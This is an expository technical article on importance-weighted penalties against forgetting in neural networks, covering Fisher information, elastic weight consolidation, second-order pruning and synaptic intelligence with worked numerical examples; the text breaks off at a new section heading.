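# Importance-weighted penalties on change: from continual learning to model editing and steering

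## Protecting old behavior with a weighted penalty

An importance-weighted penalty protects a neural network's existing behavior by discouraging some changes to the network more than others. Training a network further, or altering it to correct a single fact, often damages its other abilities. The penalty is large for changes that would affect those abilities and small for other changes. Researchers first tried the idea on small networks and now apply it to language models with billions of adjustable numbers.

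Those adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers that pass between layers are the network's activations. A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word.

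Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the usual loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the token that came next. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and training changes the weights in many small steps against the gradient. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data, usually far less than was used in the original training.

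Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behavior during such further training. It happens because the new loss has no term for the old examples, so a step that improves performance on the new data can hurt performance on the old data by any amount. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million weights on four toy tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

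A direct way to protect old behavior is to keep using the old examples. Replay mixes them into the new training data, while output matching penalizes differences between the old and new models' outputs on them. Both methods need suitable text in every round of training, and the developers of many models never release the original data. (A language model can generate a substitute itself, which Marek and colleagues found to work about as well.) A penalty on weight changes uses the old data only once, to compute a set of importance weights. These are numbers or a matrix that determine how heavily to penalize each change, and the old data is no longer needed once they are computed.

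### Expanding the old loss

Write the original weights as one long vector θ₀, the change as Δ, and the old loss as L. A Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

L(θ₀ + Δ) = L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + terms of third order and higher.

Here g is the gradient of L at θ₀, and gᵀΔ multiplies each slope by the matching change in weight and adds the results. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from a point. With two weights, ½ΔᵀHΔ is ½(h₁₁Δ₁² + 2h₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + h₂₂Δ₂²).

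At a minimum of L every slope is zero, since otherwise some small step would lower the loss. The linear term then vanishes, and the old loss rises by approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrite this as half the squared length of the change times the curvature along its direction. Two changes of equal length can therefore raise the old loss by very different amounts, depending on the curvature along each.

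The penalty follows at once. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, treat the quadratic as a stand-in for the old loss and add it to the new one, so that training minimizes

new loss + (λ/2) ΔᵀMΔ,

where M is the Hessian or some approximation to it and the number λ sets how much the old behavior counts. They show that several established methods, among them elastic weight consolidation, the best known of the family, amount to different choices of M. When M is the identity matrix, every weight counts equally and the result is the uniform penalty, also called L2.

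Dropping the linear term assumes that the slope of the old loss is zero at the trained weights. If it isn't, the omission matters most for the smallest changes. If a single weight has slope 0.1 and curvature 1, a change of 0.01 moves the loss by 0.001 through the linear term and by only 0.00005 through the quadratic one. The two terms are equal at a change of 0.2. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, consider the assumption mostly accurate, because gradient descent reaches a minimum if it runs long enough. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, object that developers typically stop training large language models well before that point. They add that the dataset used to represent the old abilities is only a proxy for the original training data, so the slopes of the loss on it need not be zero even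 if those of the original loss are.

### Measuring from the old model instead

A different starting point avoids the difficulty. Instead of the old loss, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's output probabilities and the new model's. For one input x it is

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)],

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to output y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. No change at all is therefore a minimum by construction, however well or badly the old model performs.

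Its second-order term is the Fisher information. Let s be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The Fisher information F is the average of the outer product ssᵀ, over inputs x from the old data and over outputs y that the model itself generates. Two short steps connect it to the divergence:

- Probabilities sum to one, so the average of s under the model's own probabilities is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The linear term drops out.
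- The second derivative of log p is the second derivative of p divided by p, minus ssᵀ. The first part again averages to zero, so the curvature of the divergence is the average of ssᵀ.

For a small weight change Δ, KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, so F measures how much the change alters the output distribution. The full divergence is not symmetric, but Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the same quadratic appears whichever of the two models comes first.

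The two starting points agree when the old model's probabilities already match those of the behavior to be kept. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rise in the old loss then exactly equals the average KL divergence. Otherwise, they can differ. The Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, so a penalty based on it would reward large moves along them, whereas a penalty based on F is never negative. Penalizing divergence from the old model also protects its mistakes along with its skills, because improvements are penalized like any other change.

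Ikram and colleagues reach nearly the same result by starting from the loss. They subtract the part of the loss that is linear in the network's outputs, which leaves a Bregman divergence whose slope is zero at the old model. Its quadratic term uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the curvature of the network function. For language models with the standard loss, this matrix equals the Fisher information.

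### When the quadratic holds

Neither derivation covers large changes. Yin and colleagues name three sources of error: an inaccurate matrix, the distance moved, and the size of the third derivatives. The error in the approximate gradient grows like δr + ρr², where δ bounds the error in the matrix, ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes, and r is the distance from the old weights. Descent on the approximate loss is guaranteed to lower the true loss only while the steps are small enough and the approximate gradient is larger than a threshold that accounts for this error. Lanzillotta and colleagues remark that researchers often assume, without checking, that the solutions for old and new tasks lie close together. They add that this assumption fails more easily than the assumption that the old weights are at a minimum.

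Watts and colleagues tested this quadratic approximation on language models with 60 million weights, which they trained on between 12 and 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. They computed ½ΔᵀHΔ for the actual change in each run and compared it with the observed rise in the old loss. The prediction was close when the fine-tuning steps were small, but became less accurate with larger steps or longer original training. It was usually too high, so in these runs a quadratic penalty would have been too strict about large changes, which is the safer error if the aim is to preserve old behavior. The prediction may be less accurate for commercial models, which have been trained on far more text.

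Also, an approximation that is accurate near the old weights may not stay accurate over a whole training run. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tracks facts that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning, using the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Across six models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, a local linear approximation predicted how this gap responds to small weight changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting built on it failed on new data. The approximation is linear rather than quadratic, but both kinds depend on derivatives at a single point. One reason for such failures, according to Springer and colleagues, is that the Fisher information changes as the weights move, so directions that were harmless at the start can become harmful later. One remedy is to recompute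 the Fisher information during training, as Ikram and colleagues did in a small image experiment whenever the weights had drifted by more than 25%.

The last condition is that the examples averaged to compute M, here called the preservation data, should be examples of the old behavior. A direction that none of them exercises receives zero importance. Fine-tuning data may look nothing like these examples, and a matrix computed from it would protect the wrong things.

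### Estimating the matrix

F is defined using outputs sampled from the model, but many programs use the dataset's labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the Fisher information, because the dataset's labels are not samples from the model. At a minimum of the loss, the two agree only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data relative to its capacity.

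The Fisher information and the empirical Fisher can differ greatly when a model fits its data very well. Suppose a model gives the correct answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.99, and one of its weights shifts the log-odds of "yes" one for one. The slope of log p with respect to that weight is 0.01 for "yes" and −0.99 for "no". The Fisher information averages the squared slopes using the model's probabilities, which gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label and comes to 0.0001, about a hundredth as much. A larger λ would make up for a uniform shortfall, but the shortfall varies from example to example, and the empirical version gives the most influence to the examples that the model fits worst.

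van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured what this costs in practice. The test was a benchmark that splits ten classes of small photographs into five tasks, which a network learns in turn. Final accuracy was 84.9% with exactly computed Fisher values, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% with no penalty. Exact values from only 500 examples per estimate gave 84.6%, so cutting the number of examples did less harm than cutting corners in the formula. On an easier benchmark of handwritten digits the best accuracies hardly differed, but the λ that achieved them did, in one case by orders of magnitude. Copying λ from another implementation is therefore risky. Most of the benefit on the photographs, though, came from having a penalty at all.

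The other obstacle is size. A matrix for n weights has n² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a full Fisher matrix as impractical to estimate and store for large language models. The diagonal approximation keeps one importance value per weight and sets every other entry to zero, so it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have importance 1 and their off-diagonal entry is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a penalty of ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9, while raising one and lowering the other gives ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The diagonal approximation gives a penalty of 1 for both changes. K-FAC is one compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix, and it builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices.

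*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) argues that, compared with replay, the main weaknesses of these penalties are that they ignore interactions between weights and depend on a single point in weight space. Replay estimates the old loss at the current weights, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how many old examples it keeps.

Many of these matrices are second moments. The second moment of a set of vectors x is the average of xxᵀ. The empirical Fisher, for example, is the second moment of the gradients. A covariance matrix differs in that the mean is subtracted first, which can make a large difference. If every vector in the set equals (3, 0), the covariance is zero but the second moment has a 9 in its first entry. The second moment is the right quantity for a penalty because it gives the average squared effect of adding a vector d to the weights that multiply x. If C is the second moment,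 the average of (dᵀx)² is exactly dᵀCd.

### The cheapest change that meets one demand

We can see much of what importance weights do in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a change Δ must satisfy one linear constraint, aᵀΔ = b. The vector a could hold the slopes of some output with respect to each model weight, and b the desired increase in that output. With two or more model weights, many changes satisfy the constraint. The best one minimizes the weighted penalty ½ΔᵀMΔ.

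Stanford University's *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, a set of lecture slides, solves problems of this kind with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown ν that enforces the demand. Form the expression

½ΔᵀMΔ − ν(aᵀΔ − b)

and set its derivative with respect to Δ to zero. This gives MΔ = νa, so Δ = νM⁻¹a. Putting that back into the demand gives ν = b/(aᵀM⁻¹a), and hence

Δ = b M⁻¹a / (aᵀM⁻¹a), at a cost of ½b² / (aᵀM⁻¹a).

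The inverse M⁻¹ shrinks the change along important directions and allows larger changes along unimportant ones. It exists only if every direction has some importance. If some directions have none, adding a small multiple of the identity to M makes it invertible.

Let M = diag(100, 1), so that the first weight is a hundred times as important as the second, with a = (1, 1) and b = 1. Then M⁻¹a = (0.01, 1) and aᵀM⁻¹a = 1.01. The change that minimizes the weighted penalty is about (0.0099, 0.990), and its penalty is 0.495. Minimizing a uniform penalty instead gives (0.5, 0.5), which also meets the constraint exactly but has a weighted penalty of 12.6, about 25 times as large.

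| Change | Length | Cost under diag(100, 1) | Cost if the true importances are diag(1, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted: (0.0099, 0.990) | 0.99 | 0.495 | 49.0 |
| Uniform: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| First weight frozen: (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 |

The weighted change is the longer of the first two because it keeps its penalty low by moving farther in a direction that M weights lightly. This makes it more likely to violate the condition that changes stay small. Poor importance weights can also be worse than none. If the preservation data led to a matrix with the two importances swapped, the weighted change would do about four times as much damage as the uniform one.

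The same formula appears in fact editing, where a is the input vector of the edited layer and b determines what the layer should output for it. It also appears in steering, where Δ is a change to the model's activations during inference, with the weights unchanged.

### Soft penalties and hard constraints

A soft penalty allows training to damage old behavior when the gain on the new task outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint, such as ΔᵀMΔ ≤ ε, limits the damage however large the gain. The strictest version sets ε to zero. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, under their two assumptions, learning a new task causes no forgetting exactly when ΔᵀHΔ = 0, with H summed over the old tasks. Because H has no negative curvature at a minimum, this condition confines the change to the null space of H, the set of directions in which the old losses are flat.

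Exactly flat directions may not exist. The two-weight example has none, so a limit of zero would forbid every change. Ikram and colleagues therefore use an approximate null space. They rank directions by curvature, block the steepest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and project each training step onto the rest. In the example, the first weight holds 100/101 of the curvature, or 99.01%. A threshold of 99% freezes it and yields the change (0, 1), with a penalty of 0.5, almost as good as the weighted answer. A threshold of 99.5% freezes both weights and makes the demand impossible to meet. A hard constraint is meant to control the damage directly, without the well-tuned λ that a soft penalty needs, but its threshold also needs tuning, and a small change in it can block a direction entirely.

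The new demand can also be a penalty instead of an exact constraint. Minimizing (aᵀΔ − b)² + μΔᵀMΔ gives the earlier formula with μ added to its denominator. In the example, μ = 1 produces only half of the demanded increase. As μ approaches zero, the solution approaches the one that meets the demand exactly.

Every method in this family requires choosing what to penalize (changes to weights, activations or outputs), which matrix to weight the penalty with, and which data to estimate that matrix from. The uniform penalty uses the identity matrix, which needs no data, so it is the natural baseline for the others. An importance matrix is worth estimating only if it protects more old behavior than the identity does for the same success on the new task.

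## From pruning to elastic weight consolidation (1989 to 2017)

### Deciding which weights to remove

Researchers first used the quadratic approximation for pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights, ideally ones it hardly needs. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla ranked weights by saliency rather than by size, the simplest criterion. A weight's saliency is the rise in the loss that deleting it would cause, which can be large even for a small weight if the loss curves steeply along it.

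Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would have taken far too long, so they predicted the rise from a Taylor expansion. They trained the network to a minimum first, which removes the linear term, and they ignored terms of third order and higher. They also kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, because even their network of about 2,600 weights had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries. Deleting a weight uᵢ changes it by −uᵢ, so its saliency is

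sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢuᵢ².

A weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 therefore has the same saliency, 0.5, as a weight of 1 with curvature 1.

The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete the weights with the lowest ones, retrain and repeat. Computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much work as computing a gradient. Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read digits, most of them from handwritten postal codes. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise in loss well until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. After that, the neglected interactions and higher-order terms became too large. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in performance.

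Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal approximation. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the cheapest way to set weight q to zero when all the other weights may move to compensate. This is the constrained problem solved in the previous section, with M equal to the Hessian, a equal to the unit vector e_q that picks out weight q, and b = −w_q. The solution is

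Δ = −w_q H⁻¹e_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, at a cost of ½w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq.

Suppose two weights each have curvature 1, their off-diagonal Hessian entry is 0.9, and the first weight is 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the first weight will increase the loss by ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes it and also raises the second weight by 0.45, so the loss increases by only 0.024.

Hassibi and Stork report, to their surprise, that such interactions were common and the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined. They trained a nine-weight network to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, starting from different initial weights. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon always picked a weight the network could do without. In the case they illustrate, retraining could not repair the damage done by the other two rules. On three benchmark problems based on logical rules, their pruned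 networks had 14, 15 and 4 weights and were as accurate as networks with 58, 39 and 39.

They also point out that deleting the smallest weights amounts to assuming that the Hessian is a multiple of the identity. So their experiments in effect compared a uniform, a diagonal and a full matrix, and the full matrix did best. A full matrix was manageable for their largest network, which had a few thousand weights, but it is infeasible for networks with millions.

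### The old posterior as a new prior

Pruning removes the weights with low saliency. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the same kind of importance measure to keep the weights with high importance close to their current values during further training. Unlike in pruning, the size of each change isn't known in advance, so the penalty has to remain part of the loss throughout training.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed EWC at the AI company DeepMind. They named it after a process in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things. Erasing the enlarged synaptic structures makes the mouse forget the skill. Earlier methods had also replaced old data with a quadratic penalty, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues say these worked only for small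 models, because one had to recompute the curvature at each sample and another had to invert a matrix covering all the weights. The computation EWC needs grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples.

They also argue that at least one good solution to the new task probably lies near the old weights, because a large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights.

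Their derivation treats the weights θ as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before seeing some data, and the posterior is the distribution after seeing it. For a task A with data D_A, followed by a task B with data D_B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second is the posterior after task A, which is now the prior for task B. It contains everything the old data can contribute, so storing it exactly would make the old data unnecessary.

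Nobody can store an arbitrary distribution over millions of weights. EWC therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is at the trained weights θ_A, where the slope is zero, so

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) + constant,

where H is now the Hessian of the negative log posterior. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, fills in the remaining steps. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is approximately N_A F plus the curvature of the original prior, where N_A is the number of examples and F the Fisher information. EWC ignores the original prior, keeps only the diagonal of F, and replaces N_A with an adjustable number λ. The loss to minimize is then

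L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)².

This is the penalty from the previous section with M = diag(F). In the Bayesian reading, each λFᵢ is the inverse of a variance, so it measures how precisely the old data determined weight i. Huszár notes that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to the penalty's strength, and an adjustable λ gives better control.

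A small example shows the advantage over a uniform penalty. Suppose two weights start at 0 and have importances of 9 and 0.1. The new task's loss, ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², pulls both toward 1. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + Fᵢ), so the first moves to 0.10 and the second to 0.91. A uniform penalty strong enough to hold the first weight at 0.10 would also hold the second there, and the network would barely learn the new task.

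The complete algorithm is short:

1. Train the network on task A until the loss stops falling, and save the weights θ_A.
2. Run task A's examples through the network, compute the gradient of the log-probability of an output for each, square every entry and average over the examples. This gives one Fᵢ per weight.
3. Discard task A's data.
4. Train on task B with the loss above, choosing λ by trial.
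5. Before a third task, compute new importances on task B's data and add a second penalty centered on the weights reached after task B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not specify how to carry out the second step, and they released no code. Van de Ven found that popular software libraries sum the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them, which is faster but cruder than the empirical Fisher. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is 0. On the benchmark of small photographs, this shortcut was about as accurate as the empirical Fisher once van de Ven retuned λ.

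The empirical version can also be derived without a posterior or a minimum. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts by requiring that the loss on every old example stay the same. To first order, a weight change Δ changes the loss on example n by gₙᵀΔ, where gₙ is that example's gradient. The average squared change in loss is ΔᵀMΔ, where M is the empirical Fisher. Wiest adds that later training can still make the network forget the examples it fits well, which contribute almost nothing to the importances in M.

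### Permuted digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. For each task they chose one random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. The tasks were therefore equally hard for a network that treats all pixels alike, but each needed a different solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, making 20 passes through each dataset and never returning to an earlier one.

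With plain training, performance on the first task fell sharply as soon as the second began, and fell further with the third. A uniform penalty greatly reduced this forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. The original evidence for weighting the penalty is this one set of training curves. A weaker uniform penalty would have allowed more learning and more forgetting, and the curves don't show how close the best uniform penalty would have come to EWC.

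*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* also compared EWC on longer sequences with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In earlier work, dropout had given reasonable results on up to two permutations. Each experiment covered 50 random combinations of settings, and training stopped early whenever the error on the permutations seen so far kept rising. Dropout still failed to scale to more tasks, whereas with EWC the error grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the permutation test, added a version with rotated digits, and published the results under the same title. They again found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

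Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked whether different tasks relied on different weights. They measured the overlap between two tasks' Fisher matrices on a scale from 0 to 1. When the tasks differed only by a rearranged 8 × 8 pixel square in the middle of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When almost the whole image was rearranged, the overlap dropped in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where both tasks use the same labels, the digits 0 to 9. So the network shared weights where the tasks had something in common.

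A harder test used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. It built on the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Each experiment used ten games, drawn at random from 19 that a separate DQN can learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. One network played the ten games in random order, returning to each several times. A game's penalty took effect only after 20 million frames of that game. The importances came from 100 batches of recent play, and a search over values of λ selected 400.

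Besides EWC, this agent had a module that recognized which game it was playing, a separate memory of recent play for each game, and a small set of parameters in each layer specific to each game. The score for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Kirkpatrick and colleagues averaged over ten sets of games and four random seeds.

The agent learned to play several games with the penalty, but without it the total score stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. Telling the agent which game it was playing helped only modestly, so the recognition module was not the main limitation. The agent still scored less than ten separately trained DQNs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plot that gap without giving its size, but their choice of games implies that the separate networks would total close to 10.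 They did not try a uniform penalty on Atari, so the scores cannot show whether weighting the penalty helped.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates directly. They trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights and recorded how far its score dropped. In every game they used, noise scaled inversely to each weight's importance lowered the score less than noise spread evenly, which supports the diagonal Fisher as a measure of importance. They then added noise only in directions to which the Fisher gave no importance. This should not have affected the score, but it lowered it as much as the inversely scaled noise had. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and considered this its likely main limitation.

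Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which a linear network with 1,000 weights stores random patterns one after another. At first, the memory of the first pattern fades at the same slow rate with and without EWC. As the number of patterns approaches the network's capacity, the memory begins to fade exponentially under plain training but continues to fade slowly with EWC. Past capacity, EWC does worse than plain training. Under EWC the weights can only become stiffer, so a full network can eventually neither recall old patterns nor store new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this in the digit or game experiments, probably because those networks were far from full.

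### How the penalty acts during training

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked out what this does at each training step. Let η be the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the steps, and let gᵢ be the slope of the new task's loss for weight i. The penalty adds λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ) to that slope, and collecting terms gives the update

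θᵢ ← (1 − ηλFᵢ)θᵢ + ηλFᵢθ_A,ᵢ − ηgᵢ.

The first two terms form a weighted average of the current and the old value, so each step moves the weight part of the way back to its old value before adding the new task's update. Because this happens at every step, an update made k steps ago has shrunk to (1 − ηλFᵢ)ᵏ of its original size. Lubana and colleagues describe this as a lower effective learning rate for important weights.

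Suppose the new task pushes two weights equally hard for 100 steps. A weight with ηλF = 0.001 moves about as far from its old value as 95 steps without the penalty would take it. A weight with ηλF = 0.1 moves only as far as 10 such steps would, and has almost stopped moving. It comes to rest where the penalty balances the push, at a distance of g/(λF). As with any soft penalty, an important weight can therefore still move a long way if the new task pushes it hard enough.

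Training can also become unstable under this update. If ηλF is greater than 1, the factor 1 − ηλF is negative and the pull carries the weight past its old value. The swings still shrink if ηλF is between 1 and 2, but they grow if it is above 2. With η = 0.001, λ = 3,000 and F = 1, the factor is −2. A displacement of 0.01 becomes −0.02, then 0.04, and passes 10 after ten steps, even if the new task's gradient is zero.

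A few weights are enough to cause this. Lubana and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.2 million weights on ten tasks and gradually raised λ. With EWC, training broke down when just 5 weights had ηλF above 1. Importances vary so widely that a value of λ suited to most weights can be far too large for the few most important ones. Capping ηλF at 1 for every weight prevented the breakdown and gave good accuracy, which confirms that those few weights were responsible. Lowering the learning rate also reduces ηλF, but it slows learning of the new task.

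Lubana and colleagues identified a second problem that capping does not solve. The usual measures give lower importance to layers nearer the output, though earlier research had traced most forgetting to changes in those layers. They therefore rescaled the importances and moved the weights back toward their old values in a separate step after each update. The two changes raised average accuracy by 6.2% and lowered forgetting by 4.5%.

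### Three or more tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept the penalty centered on the weights after task A and added another centered on θ_B, the weights after task B. Huszár objected that this counts task A twice, because the penalty for task A already applied while the network learned task B. θ_B is therefore a compromise between the two tasks, and a penalty that keeps the network near it already protects both.

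A single weight is enough to check this. Let task A have loss ½θ² and task B have loss ½(θ − 2)², so both have importance 1, and let λ = 1. Training on B with the penalty for A gives θ_B = 1. The tasks' true combined loss is (θ − 1)² plus a constant, which is lowest at 1. The two separate penalties, ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², add up to (θ − ½)² plus a constant. This sum has the correct curvature, but its minimum is at ½, halfway between the correct value and task A's optimum at 0.

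Huszár's alternative applies the Laplace approximation again after each task. At θ_B the slope of task B's loss plus the penalty for task A is zero, and the curvature of the sum is λ_A F_A + λ_B F_B. This gives a single penalty,

½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²,

which in the example is (θ − 1)², exactly the combined loss up to a constant. Each further task adds its importances to the running sum and moves the center to the latest weights, so the storage needed does not grow with the number of tasks. Huszár adds that experiments might never reveal the bias toward early tasks, because tuning a separate λ for each task can cancel it.

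Three of the original authors responded to the objection in *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018). They adopted the single penalty but questioned whether it is always better, since Huszár had reported no experiments. The example above gives an exact result because its losses are quadratic. In a real network, the Fisher information changes as the weights move, so the old importances would have to be recomputed at each new center, which is impossible without the old data. Moving the center also removes the only term that held the network near its earlier solutions.

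Schwarz and colleagues compared the separate penalties with the single penalty on five permuted-digit tasks, using a deliberately small and untuned network. After only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, the separate penalties gave higher accuracy. After 10,000 steps per task, they made it harder for the network to retain the most recent tasks. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that the single penalty is often the better choice when training converges and the network can satisfy all the penalties at once. On hard problems, where training often stops before that point, the extra weight that separate penalties put on early tasks can help.

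Their own version, online EWC, also lets old importances fade. After each task the running importance becomes

F* ← γF* + F_new,

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a task's importances count for 60% of their original value ten tasks later and for 8% after 49. This deliberate forgetting makes room for new tasks, and so addresses the problem of a full network in which no weight can move. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's importances to a common size before adding them. Otherwise, a game in which the agent plays almost deterministically would receive more protection than the others, because small weight changes alter such a policy more.

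Progress & Compress combines online EWC with a second network, which learns each new task without a penalty. The main network then learns to match the second network's outputs, while online EWC protects what the main network learned from earlier tasks. Schwarz and colleagues compared these methods on 50 handwritten alphabets, which the networks learned one after another in up to five rounds.

| Method | Parameters stored | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
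|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each alphabet | 5.68 million | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Plain training | 217,000 | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| EWC with separate penalties | 11.1 million | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Online EWC | 446,000 | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| Progress & Compress | 659,000 | 70.3% | 82.8% |

Online EWC did at least as well as the original with a twenty-fifth of the storage. The accuracy of both methods varied by two to five percentage points depending on the order of the alphabets, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Both beat plain training by far more than that. But after one round, even the best of these methods was 18 points less accurate than separate networks, which by then took up only half the storage of EWC with separate penalties.

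Schwarz and colleagues measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after learning between one and five others. With plain training, the network reached 98% to 125% of the score of a network trained on that game alone. With the original EWC it reached 50% to 55%, and with online EWC 49% to 57%. The shortfall was already this large after one earlier game, so online EWC's fading of old importances did little to prevent it. This weaker learning may also explain part of the gap between the original Atari agent and ten separate DQNs, since a network held close to its old weights can do worse on a new game without forgetting any old one.

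## Rival measures of importance (from 2017)

Computing EWC's importance weights takes an extra pass through the data after training and, in the exact version, a separate gradient for every possible output. Two alternatives from 2017 avoid some of this work. Synaptic intelligence accumulates importances while the network trains, and memory aware synapses computes them afterwards from unlabeled examples. Both keep EWC's quadratic penalty and diagonal approximation, and change only how each parameter's importance is calculated.

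### Crediting each weight with part of the fall in loss

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from a single training step. If weight k has slope gₖ and moves by δₖ, it changes the loss by about gₖδₖ. Adding these contributions over all steps t, with the sign reversed so that a fall in loss counts as positive, gives

ωₖ = −Σₜ gₖ(t) δₖ(t).

With exact gradients and very small steps, the ω values of all the weights add up to the total fall in loss. A weight can earn a large ω on a gentle slope simply by moving far, so Zenke and colleagues divide by the square of its net movement dₖ:

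Ωₖ = ωₖ / (dₖ² + ξ).

The small constant ξ keeps the ratio finite for weights that barely moved. The penalty on later changes Δ is c Σₖ ΩₖΔₖ², where c plays the role of λ.

Dividing the fall in loss by the squared distance the weight moved gives a measure of curvature. Suppose a single weight has loss ½hθ² and training moves it from d to 0. The loss falls by ½hd², so Ω is ½h, and with c = 1 the penalty ½hΔ² equals the old loss. For losses that are not quadratic, the curvature changes along the path and no exact relation holds.

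On permuted digits, synaptic intelligence was about as accurate as EWC. Zenke and colleagues also trained a network on six sets of small photographs in turn. The penalty gave higher accuracy than plain training on every set but the last. On every set but the first, the network trained with the penalty was at least as accurate as one trained from scratch on that set alone, apparently because it overfitted less.

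Synaptic intelligence is limited because it has to be computed during training. An essential weight in a pretrained network may hardly move during further training, and the method would then underestimate its importance.

### Measuring the sensitivity of the output

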